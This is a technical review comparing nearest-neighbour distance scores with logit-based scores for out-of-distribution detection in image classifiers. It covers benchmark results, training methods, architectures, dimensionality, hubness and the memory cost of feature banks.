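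The paper's headline figure, a 24.77-point reduction in FPR95, compares KNN with SSD+, which is a Mahalanobis-type detector, not a logit score. Both detectors used a network with contrastive training. Sun and colleagues also report that KNN beat the best baseline, a modified form of MSP called ODIN, by 18.01 points, but KNN used the contrastive network while ODIN used the ordinary one. When both used the ordinary network, KNN's lead was 1.8 points.

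Plain energy was also no longer the strongest logit-based competitor by then. ReAct had already cut energy's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%, and KNN was more than 20 points behind ReAct. The two experiments were probably directly comparable, since both reported 58.41% for plain energy.

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, KNN did better than energy on average, with an FPR95 of 29.15% against 38.02%. It wrongly accepted about half as many SVHN and Textures images as energy did, and slightly fewer from iSUN. Energy did better on the other two scene collections, LSUN-C (10.19% against 18.50%) and Places365 (42.77% against 47.84%).

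The Places365 result is the opposite of OpenOOD's for CIFAR-10, where KNN led by 2.5 points of AUROC. Both teams used a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs of ordinary training, but they used different learning-rate schedules, and Zhang and colleagues removed Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. KNN has an advantage on Textures in all of these comparisons with ordinary training, but its results on scenes vary between experiments.

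### A possible explanation

A common explanation is that a distance threshold works well on far-OOD images because their features lie in empty regions, but can fail on near-OOD images, whose features lie close to the ID classes and whose logits carry more useful information.

Suppose features lie on a circle, as in the earlier example, and the detector uses $k = 1$. Classes A and B are compact, with stored features very close to 0 and 40 degrees respectively. Class C is scattered, with stored features at 180, 210 and 240 degrees. Each of C's features is 30 degrees from its nearest neighbour, a distance of $2\sin(15°) = 0.52$. If more than 5% of ID images are as isolated as these members of C, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must allow distances of up to 0.52.

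An OOD image with a feature at 20 degrees is halfway between A and B, at a distance of $2\sin(10°) = 0.35$ from each. The detector accepts it because class C sets the threshold for all classes, even though every member of A and B lies much closer than that to its own class.

Suppose instead that every feature has length 10, and that the classes' weight vectors have length 1 and point to 0, 40 and 210 degrees. The OOD image then has logits of 9.40 for both A and B and −9.85 for C. Softmax splits the probability between A and B, so the image's MSP is 0.50, compared with 0.91 for images of A and B and almost 1 for images of C. MSP therefore flags the OOD image easily.

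MaxLogit and energy don't separate the OOD image from in-distribution images. Its MaxLogit is 9.40, higher than the 8.66 of the class C images at 180 and 240 degrees, and its energy is 10.09, the same as that of an ordinary image of A. The example therefore shows how MSP can beat KNN on near-OOD images, but not how MaxLogit or energy could.

KNN wins in the opposite case, when an image's feature vector strongly matches a class's weight vector but is otherwise unlike those of the training images. This may often happen with photographs of textures. A close-up of a regular hexagonal pattern could produce a high logit for "honeycomb" while lacking much of what appears with that pattern in the training photographs.

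In the CORE paper, Yang and colleagues describe the difference as one between confidence and membership. Logits measure how strongly the classifier favours a class, and distances measure whether the input resembles the training data. They also attribute some of KNN's failures to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to become the nearest neighbours of many others. OOD features with hubs as neighbours look closer to the training data than they should. But hubness alone doesn't explain why KNN does so well on Textures and so badly on SSB-hard.

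### Testing the explanation

If near-OOD images often fall between classes, MSP should do better relative to energy on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, because MSP, unlike energy, drops when two classes have similarly high logits. The OpenOOD results fit this prediction on all four benchmarks. The table gives MSP's AUROC minus energy's, in percentage points.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
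| CIFAR-10 | +0.45 | −0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.64 | −2.01 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.84 | −0.73 |
| ImageNet-1K | +0.13 | −4.24 |

However, the differences on near-OOD images are small. On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit and energy beat KNN by about five points, roughly as much as MSP did, so competition between classes can't be the main reason KNN does worse there.

A more general reason may be that KNN's distance also reflects differences irrelevant to the class. If background, pose and lighting affect the features, they add to the distance between ID images and can hide a small but important difference between two breeds of dog.

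The relative Mahalanobis distance can test this idea, because it subtracts the distance to all the classes together from the distance to the nearest one. Anything that makes an image unusual for every class raises both distances, so its effect partly cancels. The score should therefore do better than KNN on near-OOD images and worse on images that are unusual in every respect.

On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.99% for the relative distance, slightly above MaxLogit and almost six points above KNN. On the far-OOD sets it reached only 86.38%, nearly four points below KNN. On ImageNet-200, it scored 80.20% on SSB-hard, compared with 77.03% for KNN, but 86.77% on Textures, compared with 95.29% for KNN. The features therefore contain information that separates near-OOD images, but KNN's plain distance uses it poorly. CIFAR-100 fits this pattern less well,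 since the relative distance was also half a point ahead of KNN on far-OOD images there.

If unusual activations cause the logit scores' errors on Textures, then correcting those activations, as ReAct and ASH do, should remove much of KNN's advantage there. On ImageNet-200, energy had an AUROC of 90.79% on Textures. ReAct raised it to 92.86% and ASH to 94.77%, close to KNN's 95.29%. On SSB-hard, ReAct and ASH were slightly worse than energy. Unusual activations are therefore a plausible cause of the logit scores' errors on Textures, but not on SSB-hard.

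### Why CIFAR-10 is an exception

KNN had the best near-OOD result of all the post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, contrary to the simple rule that distance scores work better on far-OOD data and logit scores on near-OOD data. Comparing the two CIFAR benchmarks helps explain this result, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each serve as the OOD set for the other.

| ID data | OOD set | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit |
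|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.73 | 87.19 | 86.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.02 | 78.47 | 79.21 |

Swapping which of the two collections is ID and which is OOD lowered KNN's AUROC by 12.7 points, MSP's by 8.7 and MaxLogit's by 7.1, which was enough to reverse the ranking. The network architecture and the similarity between the two collections stayed the same, so the reversal must come from the set of ID classes and what the network learned from it.

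CIFAR-10 has ten distinct classes, and the network classifies 95% of its test images correctly. The network's features probably form tight, well-separated groups, which would allow a strict distance threshold. A leopard image from CIFAR-100 may get a high probability for "cat", because no other CIFAR-10 class is much like a leopard, but the image's feature can still lie outside the group of cats.

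CIFAR-100 has many classes that look alike, and the network's accuracy is only 77%. A CIFAR-10 cat has possible neighbours among the leopards, tigers, foxes and raccoons. The softmax spreads its probability over several classes, which helps MSP, but the feature bank contains many plausible neighbours, which hurts KNN.

Tiny ImageNet is near-OOD for both classifiers, and KNN's lead on it over the best plain logit score was also smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID data (0.44 points) than with CIFAR-10 (2.69 points). The two ImageNet benchmarks also share their OOD images. Going from 200 to 1,000 ID classes lowered KNN's near-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points and MaxLogit's by 6.4.

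These comparisons don't isolate the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so each class also has fewer stored features. The ImageNet benchmarks use different networks, with 512-dimensional features for ImageNet-200 and 2,048-dimensional features for ImageNet-1K. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict how far KNN trails, because the gap was larger on ImageNet-200, where accuracy is 86%, than on CIFAR-100. An experiment that varied only the similarity of the ID classes would be a better test.

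### ID objects in the OOD sets

SSB-hard is difficult partly because some of its images are wrongly labelled as OOD. The NINCO paper sampled 400 images from each of several popular OOD sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet-1K object. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, this left 368 images from OpenImage-O, 288 from Textures and 208 from SSB-hard. If the samples are representative, nearly half of SSB-hard and more than a quarter of Textures show something that an ImageNet classifier should recognise. A detector may be right to accept such an image, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

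*Fi-ImageNet-1k* measured the effect by running 21 post-hoc detectors on a large EVA-02 transformer and taking the best result for each dataset. On Textures, the lowest FPR95 was 21.2% for the full set and 9.7% for the cleaned sample, both from Mahalanobis++. On SSB-hard, the lowest FPR95 fell from 33.1% to 24.0%, and the best detector changed from ViM, which uses both features and logits, to plain energy.

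That change of winner is weak evidence about the two families. With only 208 images, an FPR95 of 24% has a standard error of about 3 points, which could easily change the order of two similar detectors. But it does mean that KNN's 62.57% AUROC on SSB-hard understates how well it detects objects that really are new, though the full set alone doesn't show by how much. The logit scores' AUROCs are understated too, and the mislabelled images may not affect both families equally.

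### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmark tests whether detectors wrongly flag images that show the training classes but differ from the training images in style, quality or source. It adds 50,000 such images to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-1K test images. Of these, 10,000 come from ImageNet-C, which has artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, 30,000 from ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes. The OOD images stay the same.

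In this test, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues report the same measures for SHE, which compares a test feature with stored patterns for each class. SHE's AUROC fell from 73.78% to 61.21% on near-OOD images and from 90.92% to 83.04% on far-OOD images.

You can't see from these averages how badly the detectors did on the added, shifted images. The AUROC for the combined ID set is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the ordinary images and the shifted ones, which make up 50,000 of the 95,000. Solving for the AUROC on the shifted images gives these estimates.

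| Score | Shifted ID against near-OOD | Shifted ID against far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47% | 61% |
| SHE | 50% | 76% |

Neither MSP nor SHE was better than chance at distinguishing a shifted image of a known class from a near-OOD image, and MSP rated the near-OOD image as more ID-like slightly more often than not. SHE kept more of its ability to detect far-OOD images than MSP did, so comparing features with stored ones doesn't necessarily cause more false alarms than using softmax confidence. However, SHE is only a rough guide to KNN because it uses class patterns instead of distances to individual images.

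KNN is weak here if the bank contains only ordinary photographs, because a cartoon of a dog will then have close neighbours only if the network gives it nearly the same feature as a photograph of a dog. The user can add features of cartoons or blurred images to the bank without retraining the network, a remedy that isn't available with plain logit scores. But OOD cartoons may then also have close neighbours, so the user would have to check whether reducing false alarms also caused more OOD images to be missed.

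ImageNet-V2 deserves separate treatment from the other two shifted sets. Its images are ordinary photographs of the training classes, so flagging many of them would be hard to defend. Flagging a severely corrupted image is easier to defend, because the classifier may well get it wrong. The classifier's accuracy was 76.18% on the ordinary images and 54.35% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. Zhang and colleagues object that a detector that flags shifted images makes the classifier withhold answers it could have got right. At 35% accuracy, the classifier would also withhold many wrong answers, a benefit that AUROC does not measure.

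## How the network and its training change the result

KNN depends on the network's features and the logit scores depend on its output, so a change in training can help one more than the other. In this section, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

### Supervised contrastive training

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right class a higher logit than the others. The network can do this even when the features of a class are widely spread, and a wide spread forces KNN to use a loose threshold. Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) directly reduces the spread by pulling features of the same class together, and it also pushes features of different classes apart.

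During training, a small extra network called a projection head turns each penultimate feature into a shorter vector $h$ of length 1. For image $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other images of its class in the training batch and $A(i)$ all the other images in the batch. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{h_i \cdot h_a/\tau}}.$$

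The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and Sun and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose the batch contains one other image of the same class and one of a different class. If their cosine similarities to image $i$ are 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction is $e^9/(e^9+e^5) \approx 0.98$ and the loss is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

After training, KNN still uses the penultimate feature, not the projection head's output. On ImageNet, this training lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 54.68% to 38.47% and raised its average AUROC from 84.37% to 90.91%. The table gives KNN's FPR95 for each OOD set, in percent.

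| OOD set | Ordinary ResNet-50 | SupCon ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.77 | 30.18 |
| SUN | 68.88 | 48.99 |
| Places | 78.15 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 15.55 |

The improvement came entirely from the three sets on which KNN had trailed energy. Textures, where KNN was already excellent, became slightly harder.

Replacing ordinary training with SupCon reduced KNN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29.15% to 11.07%. The rate fell from 27.97% to 2.42% for SVHN, but only from 24.68% to 20.06% for iSUN. Müller and Hein tested other networks on the OpenOOD sets and also found a gain, though a much smaller one on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-34, SupCon reduced KNN's FPR95 from 46.2% to 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 66.9% on CIFAR-100.

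### Testing both scores on the contrastive network

KNN's 38.47% on the SupCon network is 20 points below energy's 58.41%, but the energy result comes from the ordinary network. The SupCon network was also more accurate (79.10% against 75.08%) and had a long training run of 700 epochs. Sun and colleagues report no logit score for the SupCon network, so their results show that SupCon helps KNN but not whether it would have helped energy as much.

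Energy can be computed on such a network once a linear classifier is fitted to its features. Müller and Hein tested both families on a SupCon ResNet-50 with 78.7% accuracy, using OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| OOD sets | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 77.3 | 70.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
| Far | 26.8 | 43.0 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
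| All five | 47.0 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 40.6 |

KNN and energy performed almost equally well overall, with energy ahead on near-OOD images and KNN on far-OOD ones. ReAct and ASH, which compute energy from edited features, did better than both. Most of the apparent 20-point advantage had disappeared, although the OOD sets also differ from those Sun and colleagues used.

*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) reports a similar result for a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 78.73%. Energy had an average FPR95 of 40.01% and KNN 42.73%. The network was probably the same contrastive one that Müller and Hein used, since they took theirs from this paper's code.

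KNN can also use edited features. When Sun and colleagues applied ReAct's cap before computing distances on their SupCon network, KNN's FPR95 fell from 38.47% to 26.45%. Over the same four OOD sets, Park and colleagues reported a much higher FPR95 of 42.42% for KNN with ReAct, compared with 32.69% for energy with ReAct. Neither paper's main comparison explains the 16-point difference between the two KNN results, so it is unclear which score gains more from the cap on contrastive features.

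SupCon helps KNN through the way it arranges the features rather than through higher accuracy. The most accurate ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested was an ordinary one with 80.9% accuracy, and KNN's FPR95 on it was 67.8%, about 21 points worse than on the SupCon network.

### Training for distances and training for logits

CIDER goes further than SupCon in preparing features for distance scores. Sun and colleagues describe it as contrastive learning based on prototypes, which are vectors that each represent a class. Training pulls each image's feature towards its class's prototype, and a dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. At test time, CIDER uses KNN.

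In the earlier circle example, a scattered third class let an OOD feature halfway between two compact classes pass. The same example shows why both parts could help. Suppose training moved the three classes to 0, 120 and 240 degrees and kept every stored feature within 5 degrees of its prototype. Two members of one class would then be at most 10 degrees apart, a distance of 0.17. A feature halfway between two classes would be at least 55 degrees from every stored feature, a distance of 0.92, so a strict threshold would easily detect it.

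Neither part of the loss uses OOD images, however, so neither guarantees that their features will land in the gaps.

LogitNorm changes training for the benefit of logit scores. With the usual loss, a network that already ranks the right class first can lower its loss further just by making all its logits larger. LogitNorm removes this option by dividing the vector of logits $\ell$ by its length during training, so that the loss uses the softmax of

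$$\frac{\ell}{\tau\,\lVert \ell\rVert}.$$

The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) now give the same loss, and the network can reduce that loss only by changing the proportions of the logits. The usual detection score afterwards is MSP.

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) compares LogitNorm with detectors on ordinary networks, with DenseNet-101 as the architecture in every case. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with AUROC in brackets.

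| ID data and OOD group | MSP | Energy | KNN | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 52.11 (91.79) | 28.40 (94.22) | 18.50 (96.36) | 19.61 (95.51) |
| CIFAR-10, near | 64.66 (85.28) | 50.64 (88.66) | 58.34 (87.90) | 55.08 (88.03) |
| CIFAR-100, six sets | 77.59 (76.47) | 57.07 (84.83) | 47.21 (85.27) | 61.10 (84.72) |

LogitNorm was far better than MSP on an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10's far-OOD images it came within about a point of KNN. On CIFAR-100 it did no better than plain energy, which needs no special training. A change in training can therefore greatly improve logit scores, as it can distance scores. If only one side of a comparison uses a specially trained network, the result reflects the training as well as the score.

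Many users can't retrain their network, especially if its pretraining data are private. They may gain more from choosing a different public network than from changing the score. On NINCO, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 65.8% for KNN and 57.0% for energy with the SupCon ResNet-50. With a large ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the figures were 38.7% and 30.7%. Changing the network reduced FPR95 by 26 to 27 points, while switching from KNN to energy reduced it by 8 to 9.

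### Comparisons across architectures

Park and colleagues compared the two scores on four ImageNet networks and averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O. They trained the ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a small network built for speed, on ImageNet-1K alone. The ViT and RegNet, a large convolutional network, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives the results as percentages, and the ID test images for its last two columns come from ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of photographs of the same classes.

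| Network | KNN FPR95 | Energy FPR95 | KNN AUROC | Energy AUROC | KNN AUROC, V2 | Energy AUROC, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.73 | 40.01 | 90.19 | 90.80 | 89.22 | 88.97 |
| MobileNet | 74.24 | 88.70 | 75.22 | 68.85 | 74.33 | 66.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.45 | 38.44 | 87.62 | 89.01 | 86.52 | 85.91 |
| RegNet-Y/16GF | 31.26 | 24.73 | 91.96 | 93.08 | 91.34 | 89.75 |

On the standard test images, KNN beat energy only on MobileNet. Even there, it did not clearly beat MSP, another logit-based score, which had a higher AUROC than KNN (79.46%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (77.04%). Energy's poor result on MobileNet is therefore due more to the energy score than to the logits.

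With ImageNet-V2 as the ID data, KNN had a higher AUROC than energy on all four networks. KNN's AUROC fell by about a point, and energy's by 1.8 to 3.3 points. A new collection of ordinary photographs apparently lowers the logits more than it moves the features away from the training images. The ImageNet-1K rankings for these networks are close enough that this mild change in the ID images can reverse them. On the ViT, however, energy still had a clearly lower FPR95 than KNN, at 47.03% against 57.98%.

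Park and colleagues used only 1% of the training features for their own detector and probably for KNN too, which can distort results on some networks. Yang and colleagues also report AUROC with the full feature bank, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Network | KNN, full bank | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.3 |
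| Swin-B | 85.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.0 |

KNN trailed energy on the ResNet-50 and ViT and led it on the Swin, by at most 2.5 points each time. One of the eight sets, ImageNet-O, contains images researchers selected because they fooled a ResNet-50 classifier, which puts logit scores on that architecture at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, KNN would probably trail by more on the ResNet-50.

Yang and colleagues also tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where KNN had an average AUROC of 80.8% and energy 77.2%. KNN's lead came from much the same datasets as on the ResNet-18. It was ahead by 12.0 points on SVHN and 11.5 on Textures, but behind by 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

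Müller and Hein's results also suggest that KNN can suit transformers. On CIFAR-100, they tested three ResNet-type networks and five networks fine-tuned from ImageNet models, four of which were transformers. KNN had a lower average FPR95 than energy on all eight, including a small ViT, where it had 31.9% against 36.1% for energy. Whether KNN works on a transformer evidently depends on the data and the training as well as the architecture.

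### Forty-four ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein made the widest comparison, running the detectors on 44 public ImageNet networks, with the full feature bank and $k = 1{,}000$ for KNN. KNN had a lower FPR95 than energy on 23 of the 44 networks. It had the lower FPR95 on 14 networks for the near-OOD sets and on 33 for the far-OOD sets.

The contrast is sharper when KNN has to beat MSP, MaxLogit and energy together, which it did on 31 of the 44 networks for far-OOD images but on only three for near-OOD images. The earlier ImageNet results therefore hold for many kinds of network. KNN is usually the better choice for the easier OOD sets, but almost never for SSB-hard and NINCO.

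The average FPR95 over the 44 networks shows the same pattern, with one complication.

| OOD sets | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 69.5 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Far | 35.1 | 44.0 | 40.4 | 45.7 | 32.3 |
| All five | 48.9 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 43.6 |

GEN, a score based on the largest softmax probabilities, outperformed KNN even on the far-OOD sets. KNN's far-OOD advantage therefore holds against the plain logit scores, but not against every score computed from the classifier's output.

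Pretraining accounts for much of the variation between networks. Twenty-three of the 44 networks were pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, or on a 12,000-class subset of it, before their final training on ImageNet-1K. KNN beat energy on only six of these, but on 17 of the other 21. The table shows each group's average FPR95 across all five OOD sets.

| Labelled pretraining on ImageNet-21K | Networks | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
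|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| No | 21 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 69.3 |

Every score was better in the pretrained group, but the difference between the groups was more than twice as large for energy as for KNN. The groups also differ in architecture, size and image resolution, so the comparison is not controlled. Matched pairs show the same pattern, though. With energy, ConvNeXtV2-B had an FPR95 of 27.2% when pretrained and 70.8% when trained only on ImageNet-1K. With KNN, the figures were 31.2% and 53.4%.

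Labels seem to matter more than the amount of pretraining data. Ten of the networks began with self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. Five of these were then trained directly on labelled ImageNet-1K, and KNN beat energy on four of them. The other five were trained on labelled ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, and energy beat KNN on all five.

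Some of energy's gain may come from the network's familiarity with the OOD classes. SSB-hard's categories come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection may have already learned to tell those classes apart. The same benefit may not carry over to OOD inputs that are new to the network at every stage of training.

### One architecture, different training

Six of the 44 networks share the ViT-B/16 architecture and its 768-entry features. Their results differ greatly, as the FPR95 figures below show.

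| Training of the ViT-B/16 | KNN, near | Energy, near | KNN, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, original settings | 60.1 | 44.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, miil settings | 69.2 | 52.6 | 28.9 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, augreg | 74.9 | 54.3 | 40.6 | 19.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, augreg2 | 73.4 | 59.1 | 30.3 | 37.1 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 57.9 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet-1K only, augreg | 83.1 | 78.1 | 53.8 | 47.2 |

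The rows for augreg and augreg2 are the most informative because these two networks differ only in fine-tuning, including the learning rate and how training images were altered. That difference was enough to change which method did better on far-OOD images. Energy led by 20.7 points on augreg, and KNN led by 6.8 points on augreg2.

ResNet-50 is a second example. Zhang and colleagues used the older public weights (76.2% accuracy), and Müller and Hein used newer weights trained with a different recipe (80.9% accuracy). The average AUROCs below weight the five OOD sets equally.

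| ResNet-50 weights | KNN | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Newer | 79.7 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 52.6 |

Energy fell from one of the two best scores to barely better than chance, although the newer classifier is more accurate. KNN lost only about three points.

Energy sums over all 1,000 classes, so when the logits are small, the other classes can outweigh the top one. Suppose an ID image has one logit of 6 and 999 logits of 0. Its energy is $\ln(403 + 999) = 7.25$. An OOD image with 1,000 logits of 0.5 has an energy of $0.5 + \ln(1000) = 7.41$, so energy ranks it as more in-distribution. MaxLogit ranks the two correctly, at 6 and 0.5, and so does MSP, at 0.29 and 0.001. A training recipe that keeps logits small could cause such reversals without harming accuracy. The order of the losses in the table fits this explanation, but confirming it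 would require examining the logits.

Across all 44 networks, energy's average AUROC ranged from 52.6% to 93.3%, and KNN's from 75.9% to 93.6%. Their best results are nearly equal, but KNN's worst is 23.3 points higher than energy's. That gap matters to someone who has to use an unfamiliar network and can't test it on realistic OOD data.

### Distances that become alike

A common explanation for KNN's failures is the "curse of dimensionality". As the number of dimensions grows, the distances from a random point to other random points become more alike. Ghosal and colleagues cite a 1990s theorem that the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest points, divided by the distance to the nearest, tends to zero.

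In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022. About 95% of the distances between such vectors therefore lie between 1.38 and 1.45, although the possible range is 0 to 2. If features behaved like this, an image's nearest neighbour would be hardly closer than any other stored image.

Ghosal and colleagues give a similar example with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube of side 1. A smaller cube holding ten of them must have a side of $(10/50{,}000)^{1/2048}$, or 0.9958, so it covers nearly the full range in every direction. With the intrinsic dimension of 19 that Gong and colleagues estimated, the side would be only 0.64, so the problem is less severe than the number of feature entries suggests.

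They also prove a theorem about the gap between the average estimated density in high-density regions, which they treat as ID, and in low-density regions, which they treat as OOD. If $\Delta(m)$ is the true gap with $m$ dimensions, the estimated gap is at least

$$\Delta(m) - O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of stored features. The subtracted term has nearly the same form as Zhao and Lai's error bound. It grows with $m$, which Ghosal and colleagues take as a reason to use fewer dimensions. But this is a lower bound on the gap, so a larger $m$ weakens the guarantee without showing that the gap itself shrinks.

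Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN) changes how the network is trained. To compute the logit of a class, it multiplies each feature entry by the class's weight for that entry and adds up only the $s$ largest products. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and $s = 2$, the logit is 5 instead of 4.5, the sum of all four. The network thus learns to depend on a few entries for each class, and these can differ between classes.

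On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, SNN lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% and raised its AUROC from 85.27% to 90.76%, with nearly the same classification accuracy. The largest reported gain was on LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.09% to 24.43%. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 58.34% to 50.10%, which made KNN only as good as the energy score on the ordinary network.

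These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the number of dimensions was the problem. At test time, SNN still measures distance with the whole feature vector, scaled to unit length. The training may have made the features more useful for measuring distance in some other way, as SupCon does without removing any dimensions.

Several other results suggest that dimension does not have a simple effect. Sun and colleagues found that KNN worked better with the SupCon network's 2,048-entry penultimate features than with its 128-entry projected features on every OOD set. They suggest that the shorter vectors had lost information. Ghosal and colleagues recognise this trade-off and report that an intermediate number of dimensions works best.

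The augreg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K come in four sizes, so they provide another check. The table gives Müller and Hein's average FPR95 over the five OOD sets.

| Network | Feature entries | KNN | Energy | KNN minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 76.2 | 55.3 | 20.9 |
| ViT-Small | 384 | 55.6 | 38.9 | 16.7 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 54.3 | 33.7 | 20.6 |
| ViT-Large | 1,024 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 21.2 |

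KNN improved as the feature vectors grew longer. Larger networks are also better in general, which could hide any harm from the added dimensions, but KNN didn't fall steadily further behind energy as the vectors grew.

The Mahalanobis distance works well on the features where KNN fails. On the augreg ViT-Base, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 54.3% for KNN. Over all 44 networks, Mahalanobis++ averaged 34.9% and KNN 48.9%. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which ID features vary a lot, so KNN's trouble on these networks is more likely to come from irrelevant variation within classes than from distances generally losing meaning in high dimensions.

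KNN sometimes outperforms the Mahalanobis distance. On the ViT-B/16 that Sun and colleagues tested, KNN had the lower FPR95 on all four OOD sets, with 7.30% against 17.56% on iNaturalist and 39.91% against 70.51% on Textures.

### Hubness

The second proposed cause is hubness, the tendency of a few stored points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. These hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, so an OOD feature that resembles no class may still be fairly close to a hub.

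Suppose every unit-length feature has a cosine of 0.5 with one shared average direction and is otherwise unrelated to the features of other classes. Two features from different classes have a cosine of about 0.25, so they are about 1.22 apart. A stored feature that points exactly in the average direction has a cosine of 0.5 with all of them, so it is 1.00 away from each. Any OOD feature with the same shared component is therefore closer to this stored feature than to the ordinary members of any class.

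One such hub would ruin the score for $k = 1$ but barely affect it for $k = 1{,}000$, because 999 other features would also have to be close. Hubness can explain failures at large $k$ only if the bank contains many hubs or if they change the whole ranking of neighbours.

Yang and colleagues attribute KNN's low AUROC on their ViT, 44.8% with 1% of the training features, to hubness. In their plots, neighbour distances separate ID from OOD images on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 but bunch together on the ViT. This is consistent with distances having become alike, but it doesn't identify hubs. Hubness is usually measured by counting how often each stored feature occurs as a neighbour, and they don't report those counts. Hubness also doesn't explain why AUROC rises to 77.8% with all the training features, since adding features from the same network doesn't remove the conditions that produce hubs.

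A direct test of hubness would count, for each stored feature, how many ID and OOD test images have it among their $k$ nearest. If a small group of features made up most of the neighbours of OOD images, and removing them improved detection, hubness would be a convincing explanation. Without such counts, it remains a plausible guess about the ViT. Fine-tuning has a large effect on networks with identical feature dimensions, and that effect must come from how training arranges the features.

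## The cost of storing and searching training features

Logit scores use numbers that the classifier has already computed, so they store nothing beyond the threshold. KNN needs the feature bank, which grows with both the number of training images and the length of each feature. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, a ResNet-50 turns each into 2,048 numbers, and a number normally occupies four bytes. The full bank therefore takes

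$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 10.5 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or 10.5 GB. The weights of the ResNet-50 itself take about 0.1 GB, so the detector needs roughly a hundred times as much memory as the classifier it protects.

An exact search compares the test feature with every stored feature. For unit-length features, each comparison is a dot product, which takes one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per vector entry.

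| Feature bank | Stored features | Entries in each | Size | Multiply-adds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 512 | 102 MB | 26 million |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 2,048 | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 1% sample | 12,812 | 2,048 | 105 MB | 26 million |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.28 million | 768 | 3.9 GB | 1.0 billion |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 1.28 million | 1,024 | 5.2 GB | 1.3 billion |

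Classifying an image with a ResNet-50 takes about four billion multiply-adds, and searching the full bank of training features adds about two thirds to that. Searching a 1% sample adds less than 1%. Sun and colleagues found that search speed hardly changed with $k$ for values below 1,000.

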